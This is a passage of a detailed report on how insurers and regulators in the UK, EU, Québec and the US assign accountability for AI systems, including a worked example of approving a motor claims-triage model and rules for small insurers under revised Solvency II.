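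Before either regulator can penalise a senior manager under this duty of responsibility, it must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that she did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of a person in her position. It can then fine her, publish a censure, or restrict or suspend her approval.

A bad outcome alone does not mean the manager is at fault. If a claims system makes an error that no reasonable test would have found, the insurer may owe customers money even though the manager has done nothing wrong.

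Reasonable steps are harder to define for AI. According to National Law Review, the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks within their areas, seeking information and expertise where they need it. A manager therefore does not have to be able to build the model, but would have a weak defence if they did not understand it.

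For example, an executive who buys a claims system might have it tested on the firm's old claims, set a limit on wrongful refusals and read the figures every month. She would be in a much better position than one who relied on the supplier's sales presentation. But if the supplier will not explain how the model works, and the system does well in tests but later fails on a type of claim nobody thought to test, reasonable people could disagree about whether she did enough. Addleshaw Goddard considers this uncertainty about the standard to be the central issue.

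### What the Treasury Committee asked for and what it got

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, took up the problem in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. According to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026), the committee recommended that the FCA give comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It also recommended that the FCA and the Bank of England run AI-specific stress tests, and that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties before the end of the year, which would give the financial regulators direct powers over them. None of these recommendations would create a senior manager for AI.

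Linklaters also records the opposing view that new standards would overlap with existing ones. Extensive rules and guidance already accompany the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This is a good argument against new rules but a weaker one against guidance. The existing rules make clear enough that an executive who runs claims is responsible for claims, but they do not settle how much testing of an opaque claims model is reasonable.

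The FCA had already ruled out AI-specific rules. In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained that the technology changes every three to six months and said that the FCA would intervene only in cases of "egregious failures that are not dealt with", as Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports. This may reassure firms that experiment, but it is less useful to a senior manager working out her duties, because a failure she should have prevented can fall well short of egregious.

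Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the official responses, which were published on 16 April 2026. The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage AI risks, and that it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during the year. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". It cited its 2023 principles on model risk, which it intends to build on, but these are addressed to banks and so do not directly help insurers' senior managers. The Bank also said that AI was among the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026. The FCA referred to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply to AI.

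In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI may change retail financial services. Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) says the review leaves the Senior Managers regime as it is, but expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. Clarification will matter to insurers that let AI agents settle claims, because a manager can no longer show reasonable care by pointing to a handler who approved each decision.

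On 19 October, the FCA published the examples of good and poor practice it had promised the committee. They include 20 short case studies and cover tools that firms buy as well as those they build, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA says the examples create no new expectations. But Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day, and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them and for the firm's overall AI strategy. The FCA thus comes close to asking for a named person, though the firm can still divide the work as it likes.

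The FCA thinks many firms under-invest in governance, and it expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms that added governance only after deployment ended up with gaps in accountability. This supports deciding who is responsible before launch, but it does not show that the same person should be responsible for every system. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA does not want firms to treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise, which fits better with leaving AI to the managers who already run each area.

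The FCA met the committee's deadline but only part of its request. The committee wanted comprehensive guidance, whereas the FCA describes its examples as illustrative and non-exhaustive. A senior manager can learn from them what well-run firms do, but not the minimum that would be enough. The FCA can reply that a fixed list of steps would soon be out of date, and that some managers would do only what was on it.

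### Québec's accountable senior manager

Québec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), expects one person to be accountable for all of an institution's use of AI, under a guideline published in the *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026). The AMF's chief executive signed the decision on 30 March 2026, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to authorised insurers, financial services cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions, and covers every use of AI, including uses unrelated to customers' files. The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) says the guideline's main aim is to ensure that institutions have governance and risk management for AI systems throughout their life.

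Under section 4.2 of the final text, senior management should ensure that one of its members is accountable ("imputable") for all of the institution's AI systems. The people responsible for the models in each system are in charge of it throughout its life and keep the accountable senior manager informed. The board has a lighter role than under EIOPA's Opinion. It makes sure that senior management promotes responsible use, that the board itself receives regular information on trends and risks, and that its members collectively have enough competence to understand the risks. Not every member must therefore have the knowledge, a point that EIOPA left open.

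The AMF's July 2025 draft guideline put each AI system under a designated AI manager who reported to the accountable senior manager (BLG, 2025). After consultation, the AMF kept the single senior manager in the final text but gave the AI managers' work to the people responsible for models under its separate guideline on model risk.

The AMF does not require insurers to create a new post. A footnote allows the accountable senior manager to hold other roles if she meets the independence expectations for each. A chief operating officer could probably take on the responsibility, but a head of internal audit would struggle to do so and still audit the systems independently. The guideline states its principles with "devrait" ("should"), and insurers may scale them to their nature, size, complexity and risk profile. *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AMF's English page,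 repeats this point about proportionality.

The guideline does not require the AMF's approval for the appointment, specify to whom the senior manager is accountable, set a personal penalty, or expressly give her the power to stop a system. Her responsibility is wider than that of a UK senior manager, who answers only for her own part of the business, but the personal consequences are much less definite. Québec's text still comes closer than EIOPA's or the FCA's to requiring a person responsible for AI.

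A good argument for the AMF's approach is that the board and the supervisor know whom to ask, and somebody is responsible for harm that arises between departments. In the UK model, every system should have an executive who can switch it off, but a problem that runs from fraud detection through claims to pricing concerns several executives, and each may see only her own part. The chief executive or the chief risk officer then has to deal with the whole problem.

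But the accountable person in Québec is responsible for systems in departments she may not run. If the head of claims refuses to suspend a system that saves money, she can do little more than complain unless the insurer has given her authority over it. Her task also grows as AI becomes part of ordinary software. The AMF limits the central inventory to systems whose risk the institution considers more than negligible, but she is accountable for every AI system. In a large insurer, she may end up signing whatever the people responsible for the models send her.

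An insurer could reduce both problems by dividing the responsibility. The head of claims would continue to answer for what the claims system does to customers. One senior manager would answer for the inventory, the common standards and the effects of systems on one another, and could suspend any system until the management body decides. The UK regime permits this arrangement, and the AMF's guideline does not seem to prevent it. The arrangement would work only if the insurer defined in writing where each manager's responsibility ends. Otherwise it would recreate the parallel responsibilities that EIOPA's expert group feared.

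### The data protection officer as a precedent

The data protection officer is the closest precedent in EU law for a compulsory AI officer. Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR have governed that officer's appointment, position and tasks since 2018. Some of these rules would suit AI better than others.

Article 37 of the GDPR requires a firm to appoint a data protection officer if its core activities require large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data. Most health and life insurers would meet this test, and so would a motor insurer that tracks how thousands of customers drive. The test depends on what the firm does with data, not directly on how many people it employs. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and the firm must give the officer's contact details to the data protection authority.

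EU legislators could write a similar rule for AI, for example one that applied to firms using it on a large scale to decide prices or claims. EIOPA could not do so in an opinion. Defining AI would cause more trouble than defining personal data does under the GDPR. Lawyers argue about exactly what counts as personal data, but an insurer can hardly claim to have none. It might well claim that its pricing formula is not an AI system, and so appoint nobody. Legislators could avoid this by making the duty depend on the use of any mathematical model to decide customers' prices or claims.

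Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The firm may not instruct her on how to perform her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and the firm must give her adequate resources and involve her in good time. An AI officer needs similar protection. She may have to tell a chief executive that a profitable system treats older customers unfairly, and the warning is of little use if the chief executive can keep it from the board. An insurer can give her a direct line to the board without any change in the law. It can also promise not to dismiss her for her advice, though this is weaker than a statutory right.

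This kind of independence does not suit an accountable executive, because a board must be able to instruct the person who runs claims and remove her if she runs them badly.

The bar on conflicts of interest is perhaps the most useful part of the precedent. Article 38 lets the data protection officer have other duties as long as these do not create such a conflict. In *X-FAB Dresden*, decided in February 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a conflict may exist where the other duties would lead the officer to determine the purposes and means of processing personal data. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority had already fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

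Some of the combinations that EIOPA's expert group allowed look doubtful by this standard. A head of IT who was also the AI officer would be overseeing systems that her own department runs. The head of the actuarial function would have the same problem wherever actuaries build the pricing models. The data protection officer looks like the safest choice because both roles are advisory, except that the group's table gives the AI officer a power of approval that the data protection officer does not have. Someone who held both posts would therefore help decide how the insurer processes personal data, which may be the kind of conflict the Court described. An insurer that wants to combine them should remove the power of approval from the AI role.

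With some adjustment, an AI officer could do the tasks that Article 39 gives the data protection officer, who advises the firm and its staff, monitors compliance, gives advice on impact assessments when asked, and acts as the authority's contact point. However, the data protection officer can check the firm against a detailed law, whereas the AI Act adds little for systems outside the high-risk class. An AI officer checking a motor claims system would have to rely on general insurance rules and, for most details, on the insurer's own AI policy, so she would have little to enforce if that policy were vague. She would also need some knowledge of law, statistics, insurance and supplier contracts, and few people know all of these well.

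Finally, the GDPR leaves liability with the firm. If an insurer fails to appoint a data protection officer, or ignores her advice and breaks the law, the authority fines the insurer, not the officer. This matches EIOPA's position that an insurer can hand over oversight tasks but not responsibility. The GDPR is therefore a precedent for a protected adviser, but not for making an AI officer personally liable for systems she cannot control. The AI officer's warnings would probably carry more weight where, as in the United Kingdom, the executive who receives them may later have to show a regulator how they responded.

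## The case for using existing functions and committees instead of a new post

EU insurers already employ people to check what the rest of the firm does. Solvency II requires the four key functions, and most insurers that handle health data or track driving also have a data protection officer. EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics observed in 2021 that these people provide several "lines of defence" against problems with AI. The phrase comes from risk management, where each department controls its own risks, the risk management and compliance functions check the department, and internal audit checks them all. On this view, an insurer should first assign AI oversight tasks to these people, and create a new post only if something important remains undone.

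The best argument for this approach is that staff in existing functions already have the knowledge needed to oversee AI, and an AI officer would have to ask them for it. Claims staff can recognise when a system refuses a valid claim, because human handlers make the same mistake. Compliance staff know the law, and actuaries know how a change in claims payments affects the firm's reserves.

The people in key functions also have authority under the law. The regulation that supplements Solvency II entitles them to speak to any member of staff and to see all the information they need, and obliges them to report major problems promptly to the management body, whereas an AI officer has only the access that her employer grants her.

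EIOPA made this approach easier in its final Opinion by letting firms extend their existing frameworks. The February 2025 draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, had mentioned only IT, data and AI strategies. A footnote in the final text adds that an insurer's existing complaints procedures would normally be enough for customers harmed by an AI system.

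### What each function does

The table sets the tasks in EIOPA's Opinion beside the expert group's fuller account, which covers more people.

| Who | Task in EIOPA's Opinion | What the expert group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Verifies that the firm's use of AI is lawful | Follows changes in the law and checks deployed systems against them |
| Internal audit | Verifies the same | Tests the quality of the algorithms and whether the governance process works |
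| Data protection officer | Verifies that AI systems process personal data lawfully | Joins at the outset, when the firm assesses the effect on privacy |
| Actuarial function | Controls the AI systems within its own tasks | Considers AI in other areas on which its work relies |
| Risk management | No entry | Reviews whether existing controls still work when people intervene less often, and tightens controls on data |
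| Developers | No entry | Build ethical principles into project plans and keep a catalogue of AI systems for the control functions |
| End users, such as claims adjusters | No entry | Explain their work to developers, help to label past cases and report shortcomings |

The group also gave the IT security officer the task of protecting data and models, and suggested that human resources organise training.

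EIOPA adopted the verb "verifies" late, after a draft in which it wanted compliance and audit to "ensure" that the use of AI was lawful. That would have made them answerable for a result they don't control, since the claims department runs the claims system. It would also have been hard to reconcile with internal audit's independence, because auditors who must ensure that a system is lawful have a stake in finding that it is.

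However, compliance and audit verify only that the use of AI is lawful, and a lawful claims model can still be inaccurate. The actuarial function would notice this in a model that calculates technical provisions, but most claims models are outside its tasks, and nobody on EIOPA's list has to check that those models are accurate.

Risk management would be the obvious existing function to oversee AI, but neither the draft nor the final Opinion lists it separately. This omission has little legal effect, because EIOPA introduces the list with "in particular", so it is not exhaustive, and Solvency II requires a risk management function regardless.

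The omission matters more in practice. Insurers have to assess the impact of each AI system before deciding how closely to control it, and EIOPA assigns this assessment to "undertakings" without specifying who inside them should do it. A firm that copied the list into its AI policy would assign the legal checks but not the impact ratings, which the developers would probably end up doing. An insurer that relies on its existing functions should therefore add risk management to the list and make it responsible for both the impact ratings and the limits on error.

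### Who approves, who advises and who is told

The expert group illustrated the division of work with a table for the design phase of an AI system. In the table, "A" means the person approves the system, "C" means the developers consult them, and "I" means they receive information.

| Role | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management board | A | I | I |
| Head of IT | A | A | I |
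| Developers | A | A | A |
| Data protection officer | C | C | C |
| AI or data officer | A | A | C |
| Compliance | A | C | C |
| Risk management | C | C | I |
| Internal audit | I | I | I |
| Actuarial function | C | C | I |

In this example, risk management never approves anything, and the department that will use the system does not appear. A head of claims could therefore receive a claims model that she had no formal right to reject.

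### A claims-triage model from proposal to launch

Suppose a motor insurer receives 20,000 claims a year, and its handlers take two days to sort them. The head of claims proposes a model that sends each new claim to fast payment, a handler or the fraud investigators. The numbers are invented.

The firm first rates the model's impact. The developers suggest "medium" because the model only sorts claims and doesn't refuse any. Risk management disagrees because the model affects every customer who claims, nobody reviews the sorting before it takes effect, and motor liability cover is compulsory. All three factors are among EIOPA's criteria for impact, and the firm settles on "high".

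Claims handlers then help the developers label old claims as honest or fraudulent. This takes some care, because the files show only the fraud that investigators found. If investigators looked hardest at young drivers, the model will learn to flag young drivers more often too.

In a test on last year's claims, almost two-thirds of the customers whom the model sent to the investigators had done nothing wrong, even though it wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest claims. About 2% of the claims, or 400, were fraudulent, and the model caught 320 of them. The other 19,600 claims were honest, so the 3% it wrongly flagged made up 588 of the 908 customers sent to the investigators.

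The developers now consult the people marked "C". The data protection officer asks whether the model needs each customer's full address and how long the firm will keep the scores. Risk management asks who will sort the claims if the model fails.

The actuaries raise a problem that nobody in claims had considered. They estimate the eventual cost of a year's claims from the amount paid in the first twelve months, which has usually been half of the total. If the model speeds up payment so that the firm pays 60% in the first year, the firm will have paid €60 million on claims that will eventually cost €100 million. An actuary who still assumed one half would double the €60 million and estimate €120 million. The actuarial function therefore has to know about the model, even though it does not control it.

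Compliance has to approve any high-impact system, and it refuses to approve this one. As the expert group pointed out, an insurer always has to prove fraud, and a score is not proof. Compliance wants the model to flag fewer honest customers, and a handler to look at each flagged claim before anyone contacts the customer. The developers raise the score at which the model flags a claim. The model now flags 196 honest customers instead of 588, but catches only 240 of the 400 fraudulent claims.

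The management board has to decide whether sparing 392 honest customers an investigation is worth missing 80 more frauds. The decision comes to the board because the model is high-impact, and the board has a special competence to make it that the head of IT and the developers lack. The board accepts the stricter setting, the remaining approvers sign, and internal audit receives the file so it can plan a later test.

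If the firm had accepted the "medium" rating, neither the board nor compliance would have had to approve the model. In a firm without an AI officer, only the people who build and run the technology would have decided whether to approve it. An insurer that follows the table but does not appoint an AI officer therefore has to give the officer's approval role to someone else outside the technology teams, such as risk management, compliance or a committee.

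### What an AI committee adds

The expert group considered it good practice to set up a committee of people from actuarial work, risk, compliance, data protection, law and technology. The committee would meet regularly to review the systems the firm is developing, using or buying, and staff could bring it risks they cannot resolve themselves. Some large firms already had ethics committees, and the group thought these could merge with the new committee.

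A committee would have helped with the triage model. The actuaries raised their point about reserves because the developers asked them, and under a "low" rating the actuaries would only have been informed. In a committee meeting, an actuary can raise such a point even if nobody thought to ask.

The group warned that these committees should "avoid becoming too formalistic", but didn't elaborate. For example, members might receive a long paper the evening before a meeting and approve the system because every box is ticked. Such a committee might go a year without rejecting a proposal. Supervisors could check the minutes to see whether the committee has ever rejected or changed a system and whether it reviews systems again after launch.

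A committee also can't act between meetings. If the triage model starts flagging every claim from one repair chain, somebody has to switch it off the same day. The firm can give this power to the head of claims, with a duty to tell the committee afterwards. Without such a rule, the committee may slow the response, because each manager can wait for it to meet.

### The actuaries' claim to a role

The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) argues for building on existing functions and believes its own members have much to offer. In *EIOPA Consultation*, its response to the draft, the AAE reported that some members doubted the need for a distinct "AI function". It suggested that risk management, compliance and the actuarial function may be able to deal with AI, which it called a "methodological enhancement" and not necessarily a structural change in governance. Many members wanted insurers to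 treat AI risks within their general risk management.

Elsewhere in the same response, however, the association proposed clear accountability at senior management level and mentioned a Chief AI Officer as one option, possibly an executive who also holds another position. It also wanted a senior person to be explicitly responsible for ethical risks. Its reason, that these risks could otherwise be overlooked even when the board knows about them, is close to the argument for a named person.

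The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) bases its case for actuaries on their skills in data analysis, risk management and regulation. An October 2025 note by its AI working group, which the AAE says is not an agreed position, adds that actuaries must meet standards of education and conduct and keep their training up to date, and that their professional bodies can discipline them if they fall short.

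Unlike most data scientists, actuaries belong to a professional body that can discipline them. An actuary under pressure to approve a weak model therefore has more to lose by giving in, and can cite a professional code when refusing. Actuaries also have long experience of explaining models to boards and supervisors.

But the association represents nearly 30,000 actuaries, who would gain work and influence from a larger role in overseeing AI. It describes its advice as "totally independent of industry interests", which may well be true of the insurance industry but does not cover the profession's own interests. Neither document offers evidence that insurers make fewer mistakes with AI when actuaries oversee it.

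The claim is also stronger for some systems than for others. An actuary is well placed to judge a pricing model, as long as she did not build it. Her training prepares her less well to judge a language model that reads doctors' letters. AAE asked EIOPA to add model governance policies to the actuarial function's tasks, but EIOPA did not. Actuaries should sit on an AI committee, but their professional standards alone do not show that they should chair it.

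### Insurance Europe's objection to added duties

Insurance Europe goes further than the actuaries and argues that insurers need no new posts or duties. In its response to the draft, it said that Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive, the GDPR and DORA already give insurers enough means to manage AI, and that insurers already have demanding risk management and internal governance systems. It argued that new requirements would not protect customers better and could keep insurers from benefiting from innovation.

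Insurance Europe complained that the word "should" turns interpretation into obligation. A supervisor who reads that an insurer "should" keep certain records is likely to ask for them, and an insurer that doesn't have them will have to explain why. The sentence then works much like a rule, although no legislator voted for it. Insurance Europe therefore wanted EIOPA to show which law each expectation came from.

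The federation is right about how supervisors are likely to use the text, but its argument about cost is harder to follow. It maintained that insurers' frameworks already reflect the Opinion's principles, and also that applying the Opinion would bring significant costs. Both can be true if insurers control their systems well but do not document how. The cost would then come mainly from producing documentation, which supervisors have good reason to want because without it they cannot tell a well-controlled firm from one that only claims to be.

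EIOPA made several of the changes the federation had requested. The annex to the draft listed records that "should be kept" for riskier systems, and EIOPA now says they "could be kept". Firms should use fairness metrics "where appropriate". They must make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, whereas the draft called for data free of bias. But most of the expectations still use "should", and EIOPA did not separate duties from suggestions.

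Removing "should" did not always lighten the duty. In the draft, members of the management body "should be responsible" for the use of AI, and in the final text they "are responsible". EIOPA presumably regards the final wording as restating Article 40 of Solvency II.

If existing law is sufficient, it must be possible to say who does what under it. Insurance Europe did not set out such a division of work, but US state regulators have come closer.

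### A written programme in the United States

American states supervise insurance separately, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted its *Model Bulletin* on insurers' use of AI systems. It applies in a state only once that state's regulator issues it, and more than twenty have. Like EIOPA, the NAIC started from existing law, chiefly state laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement.

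They expect every insurer to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI systems that make or support regulated decisions. The programme should cover the whole business, from product design and marketing to pricing, claims and fraud detection, and include systems the insurer buys. The insurer may write a separate programme or make it part of its existing risk management, and may scale it to its use of AI.

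Senior management is responsible for the programme and for the firm's AI strategy, and answers to the board or one of its committees. The commissioners do not ask for an AI officer. They let insurers use existing governance structures or create new ones. Their example is a committee with members from the business units, actuarial work, data science, underwriting, claims, compliance and law. This committee includes claims, whose head was missing from the European table.

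The commissioners also suggest that the insurer set out how far each person's authority extends, who decides when people disagree, and how staff escalate a problem. For the triage model, the programme might record that the head of claims owns it, risk management sets the limit on wrongly flagged customers, and the committee hears any dispute between them. This is the most useful part of the bulletin for a firm without an AI officer because it covers both the functions and the boundaries between them.

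The bulletin leaves insurers a good deal of freedom. A firm can show by other means that it obeys the law, and "senior management" may be a dozen people. Regulators can ask for the programme and the records behind it, and the NAIC has since worked on a supplement to help examiners do so. But a firm could write an impressive programme without anyone there knowing which parts they are responsible for.

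### Colorado's named individuals

Colorado has a binding rule on the same subject. Its Division of Insurance issued Regulation 10-1-1 for life insurers in 2023, and in October 2025 extended it to private passenger motor insurance and health benefit plans. It applies only when an insurer uses external consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, or algorithms and predictive models that draw on such data. The triage model would fall under the regulation if it used customers' credit scores, but probably not if it used only the insurer's own claims files.

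Insurers within its scope need a governance framework that the board or a board committee oversees, with senior management accountable for strategy. They must also have a cross-functional governance group, which the NAIC only suggests. Its members come from areas such as law, compliance, risk management, underwriting, actuarial work and data science.

The insurer reports to the Division every year on its compliance. The report gives the title and qualifications of each person responsible for compliance and the specific requirements that person is responsible for. A company officer signs the report and attests that the insurer complies. If the insurer cannot attest to this, it submits a plan to correct the problem. If an insurer does not use external consumer data, an officer attests to that instead.

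The officer who signs need not be an AI officer or run any of the systems. Her signature still has some value, because she is likely to ask the people responsible for the work what they have done before she signs. The list of individuals is probably more useful. An insurer can spread the work over ten existing employees, but if it cannot name someone for a requirement, it discovers the gap before the regulator does.

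### Whether shared responsibility leaves gaps

The main weakness of relying on existing functions is that a system can fail even when each of them does its job properly. Suppose a large repair chain changes the layout of its invoices a year after launch. The triage model misreads them and starts sending the chain's customers to the fraud investigators. IT finds no fault because the software is running normally. Compliance approved the model, and no law has changed. The data protection officer sees no misuse of personal data, and internal audit will not test the model until spring. The handlers have noticed something odd but trust the model's output over their own judgement.

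The European texts do not fully close this gap. The expert group's table ends with the design phase. EIOPA does expect firms to monitor performance to catch such a decline, and its final Opinion adds that they should test for connections between AI systems. But it again addresses these expectations to "undertakings", so an insurer can accept them without assigning them to anyone.

An AI officer might have caught the problem sooner, since her job would be to watch all the systems. She would still have needed the figures from claims and someone with the power to stop the model. A firm can get much of the same protection by giving each system one owner in the department that uses it. The owner reads the error figures, listens to the handlers and suspends the system if necessary, and risk management checks that she does. In the invoice case, the head of claims, as owner, would have seen the investigators'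 workload rise and could not have left the matter to a colleague.

System owners are less help with problems that arise between their systems, such as the effect of faster payments on the reserves. The committee has to handle these, so its members need time to follow systems outside their own departments. A firm with five AI systems can probably manage this at a monthly meeting, but a firm with two hundred needs somebody to keep the catalogue, chase the owners for figures and compare systems across departments. Existing staff can share that work for a while, but as it grows it becomes a full-time job for one person, who is then in effect an AI officer.

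## The case for lighter duties for small insurers

An insurer with forty employees can rarely spare one of them to oversee its AI systems full-time. It may have one actuary, one lawyer and two people in IT. Those who favour lighter duties for such firms argue that an insurer's duties should depend on its size and complexity, because the same duty costs a small firm more per customer and may achieve less there.

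### Costs, staff and suppliers

Much of the cost of overseeing an AI system is the same however many customers the system affects. Suppose testing, documenting and monitoring a claims model costs €60,000 a year. An insurer with 500,000 claims a year then pays 12 cents per claim, while one with 5,000 pays €12. If the cost is high enough, the small insurer will do without the model, even if using it would have meant paying honest claims faster. Larger competitors then gain an advantage unrelated to how well they control their own systems.

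Little data supports this argument. Insurance Europe gave no figures for the significant costs it expected from the Opinion. The Central Bank of Ireland's survey offers some indirect support. According to Mondaq, insurers named costs and a shortage of skilled people among their difficulties with AI. The shortage probably affects small firms more, because losing one specialist may leave them with none.

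Small firms also have less to coordinate. If the head of claims sits across the corridor from the actuary, the actuary will probably hear about a new claims model before anyone sends her a form. A committee would add agendas and minutes for people who already talk to each other.

A small insurer that cannot build its own AI model has to buy one, and it has little bargaining power with suppliers. A software firm that grants a large group the right to audit its product may offer a small mutual only its standard contract. Mondaq reports that buying off-the-shelf products is a popular strategy in Ireland. Across the EU, however, insurers develop most of their AI systems in-house, according to EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). Even so, dependence on suppliers may well be typical of insurers with very few IT staff.

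A small insurer also learns less from its own tests. If it reopens 200 valid claims and finds that the system wrongly refused 6, the measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. A large insurer can narrow that range by reopening thousands of claims, but a small one may not have that many.

This is a good reason not to expect every small firm to run its own full set of tests, but somebody still has to run them. Ten mutuals that use the same product could share one external audit, so a €60,000 audit would cost each of them €6,000. EIOPA already accepts external audits where an insurer cannot get enough information from a supplier, so firms could reduce the fixed cost without any change in the standard.

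### What Article 41 allows

The legal basis for lighter duties is Article 41(2) of Solvency II, which requires an insurer's system of governance to be proportionate to the "nature, scale and complexity" of its operations. Of these criteria, scale most clearly favours small firms. Complexity favours a firm that uses one bought model over a firm with forty models that use one another's outputs. The nature of the operations can count against a small firm, for example if its software refuses claims without a human handler.

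Article 41(2) adjusts the system of governance, but every insurer still needs an effective one. A small firm may therefore record its AI systems in a spreadsheet where a large one would buy specialised software, but it must know which systems it uses.

The law firm Arthur Cox finds the same standard of nature, scale and complexity in Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive and DORA. Insurance Europe points out, however, that Article 25(1) of the distribution directive, on product approval, requires measures proportionate and appropriate to the nature of the insurance product, not the size of the firm. The argument from size is therefore strongest for internal organisation, such as committees, posts and reports, and much weaker for the care an insurer takes over what it sells.

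### Which insurers count as small and non-complex

Until now, insurers and supervisors have had to work out case by case what proportionality means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which revises Solvency II, defines a class of "small and non-complex undertakings". Member states must apply the new rules from 30 January 2027.

An insurer must meet all the criteria for its type of business in each of the two financial years before classification. Premiums in the table are annual gross written premiums, before any deduction for reinsurance.

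| Criterion | Life insurer | Non-life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Life technical provisions not higher than €1 billion | Non-life premiums not higher than €100 million |
| Interest rate risk | Capital requirement not higher than 5% of technical provisions | None |
| Underwriting result | None | Average combined ratio below 100% over three years |
| Business in other member states | Premiums lower than either €20 million or 10% of total premiums | Same |
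| Aviation, marine, goods in transit, credit and suretyship | None | Not higher than 30% of non-life premiums |
| Investment risk | Capital requirements for market risk and some related risks not higher than 20% of total investments | Same |
| Reinsurance accepted from other insurers | Not higher than 50% of total premiums | Same |
| Solvency Capital Requirement | Met | Met |

The combined ratio is claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums, so an insurer with a ratio below 100% makes money on its underwriting. The Solvency Capital Requirement is the amount of capital an insurer should hold under Solvency II. A firm with at least 20% of its technical provisions in life business and at least 40% of its premiums in non-life business has to meet every criterion in both columns.

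Some firms can never qualify, including most parent companies of insurance groups and firms that calculate their capital requirement with their own internal model. Captives, which insure the companies of their own group, can qualify more easily.

These criteria all concern financial risk, not AI or the treatment of customers. A motor insurer with €100 million in premiums and an average premium of €400 has 250,000 policies. It could let software decide every claim and still count as non-complex. The AAE raised a similar difficulty during EIOPA's consultation when it asked whether a small insurer's claims system should be judged by the insurer's size or the system's effect.

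Some insurers are so small that Solvency II does not apply to them. The directive raises the limits for this exclusion to €15 million in annual premiums and €50 million in technical provisions, and further conditions apply. DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), which describes EIOPA's replies to the consultation, reports that EIOPA still wants firms outside the insurance laws to apply principles such as fairness and human oversight proportionately. This is hard to reconcile with EIOPA's position that it only interprets existing law, because a firm outside a law has no duties under it for EIOPA to interpret.

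### How an insurer obtains the status

The insurer notifies its home supervisor and encloses evidence that it meets the criteria. It also declares that it plans no strategic change in the next three years that would stop it meeting them, and lists the reliefs it expects to use. The supervisor has two months to object, or four months for notifications that arrive in the first six months of the new regime. If the supervisor does not object, the insurer obtains the status when the period ends. A firm that sends a complete notification on 1 February 2027 would have its answer by about 1 June.

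The supervisor can object only if the insurer fails the criteria, does not meet its capital requirement without transitional measures, or has more than 5% of the home country's life or non-life market. Poor control of AI is not a ground for refusing the status, but under Article 29c a supervisor with serious concerns, which include an ineffective system of governance, may later ask the insurer to give up one or more reliefs. A small insurer that let its claims model run unchecked could therefore lose the right to combine posts.

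An insurer that no longer meets the criteria must tell its supervisor without delay. If it fails them for two consecutive years, it loses the status from the following financial year.

### The reliefs that affect AI oversight

Insurers in the new class may use the reliefs without applying for them, with one exception shown in the table below. Other insurers can apply for most of the reliefs under Article 29d if they can justify each one by the nature, scale and complexity of their risks. EIOPA supported this second route in its January 2025 advice, according to MLex's *EU’s Solvency II proportionality rules endorsed by Eiopa* (2025).

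| Relief | Small and non-complex insurer | Other insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One person may hold several key functions, except internal audit | Automatic | Prior approval |
| Review written policies at least every five years instead of every year | Automatic, unless the supervisor wants more frequent reviews | Prior approval, as Article 29d seems to allow |
| Assess its own risks and solvency every two years instead of every year | Automatic, unless the supervisor wants more frequent assessments | Prior approval |
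| Report to the supervisor on governance and risk up to every five years instead of every three | Needs the supervisor's permission | Prior approval |
| Publish a full description of its governance every three years instead of every year | Automatic | Not available |

None of these reliefs mentions AI, but they affect AI oversight because an insurer that follows EIOPA's advice to use its existing frameworks will put its AI rules into the same policies and give the work to the same people.

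Allowing small insurers to review their policies only every five years is the relief most likely to cause trouble. An insurer that reviewed its policies in 2021 and not again until 2026 would have kept policies written before ChatGPT for years after its release. Article 41 limits the danger by requiring all insurers, including small ones, to adapt their policies to any significant change in the area concerned. However, somebody has to notice that a change is significant. A supplier may add a language model to a claims product in a routine update, and a small firm with no annual review could easily miss it.

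### Staffing a small mutual

Suppose a mutual insurer has 40 employees and sells motor and home insurance in one country. It has 90,000 policies, €36 million in premiums and an average combined ratio of 97%. It meets its capital requirement, takes little investment risk and accepts no reinsurance, so it qualifies. It has bought a claims model that pays small claims automatically and sends the others to handlers with a fraud score.

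Under the general rule in the revised Article 41, the mutual would need four different people for its four key functions. With the relief it could manage with fewer:

| Person | Posts | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actuary | Actuarial function and risk management | Rates each system's impact, sets error limits and follows the effect on reserves |
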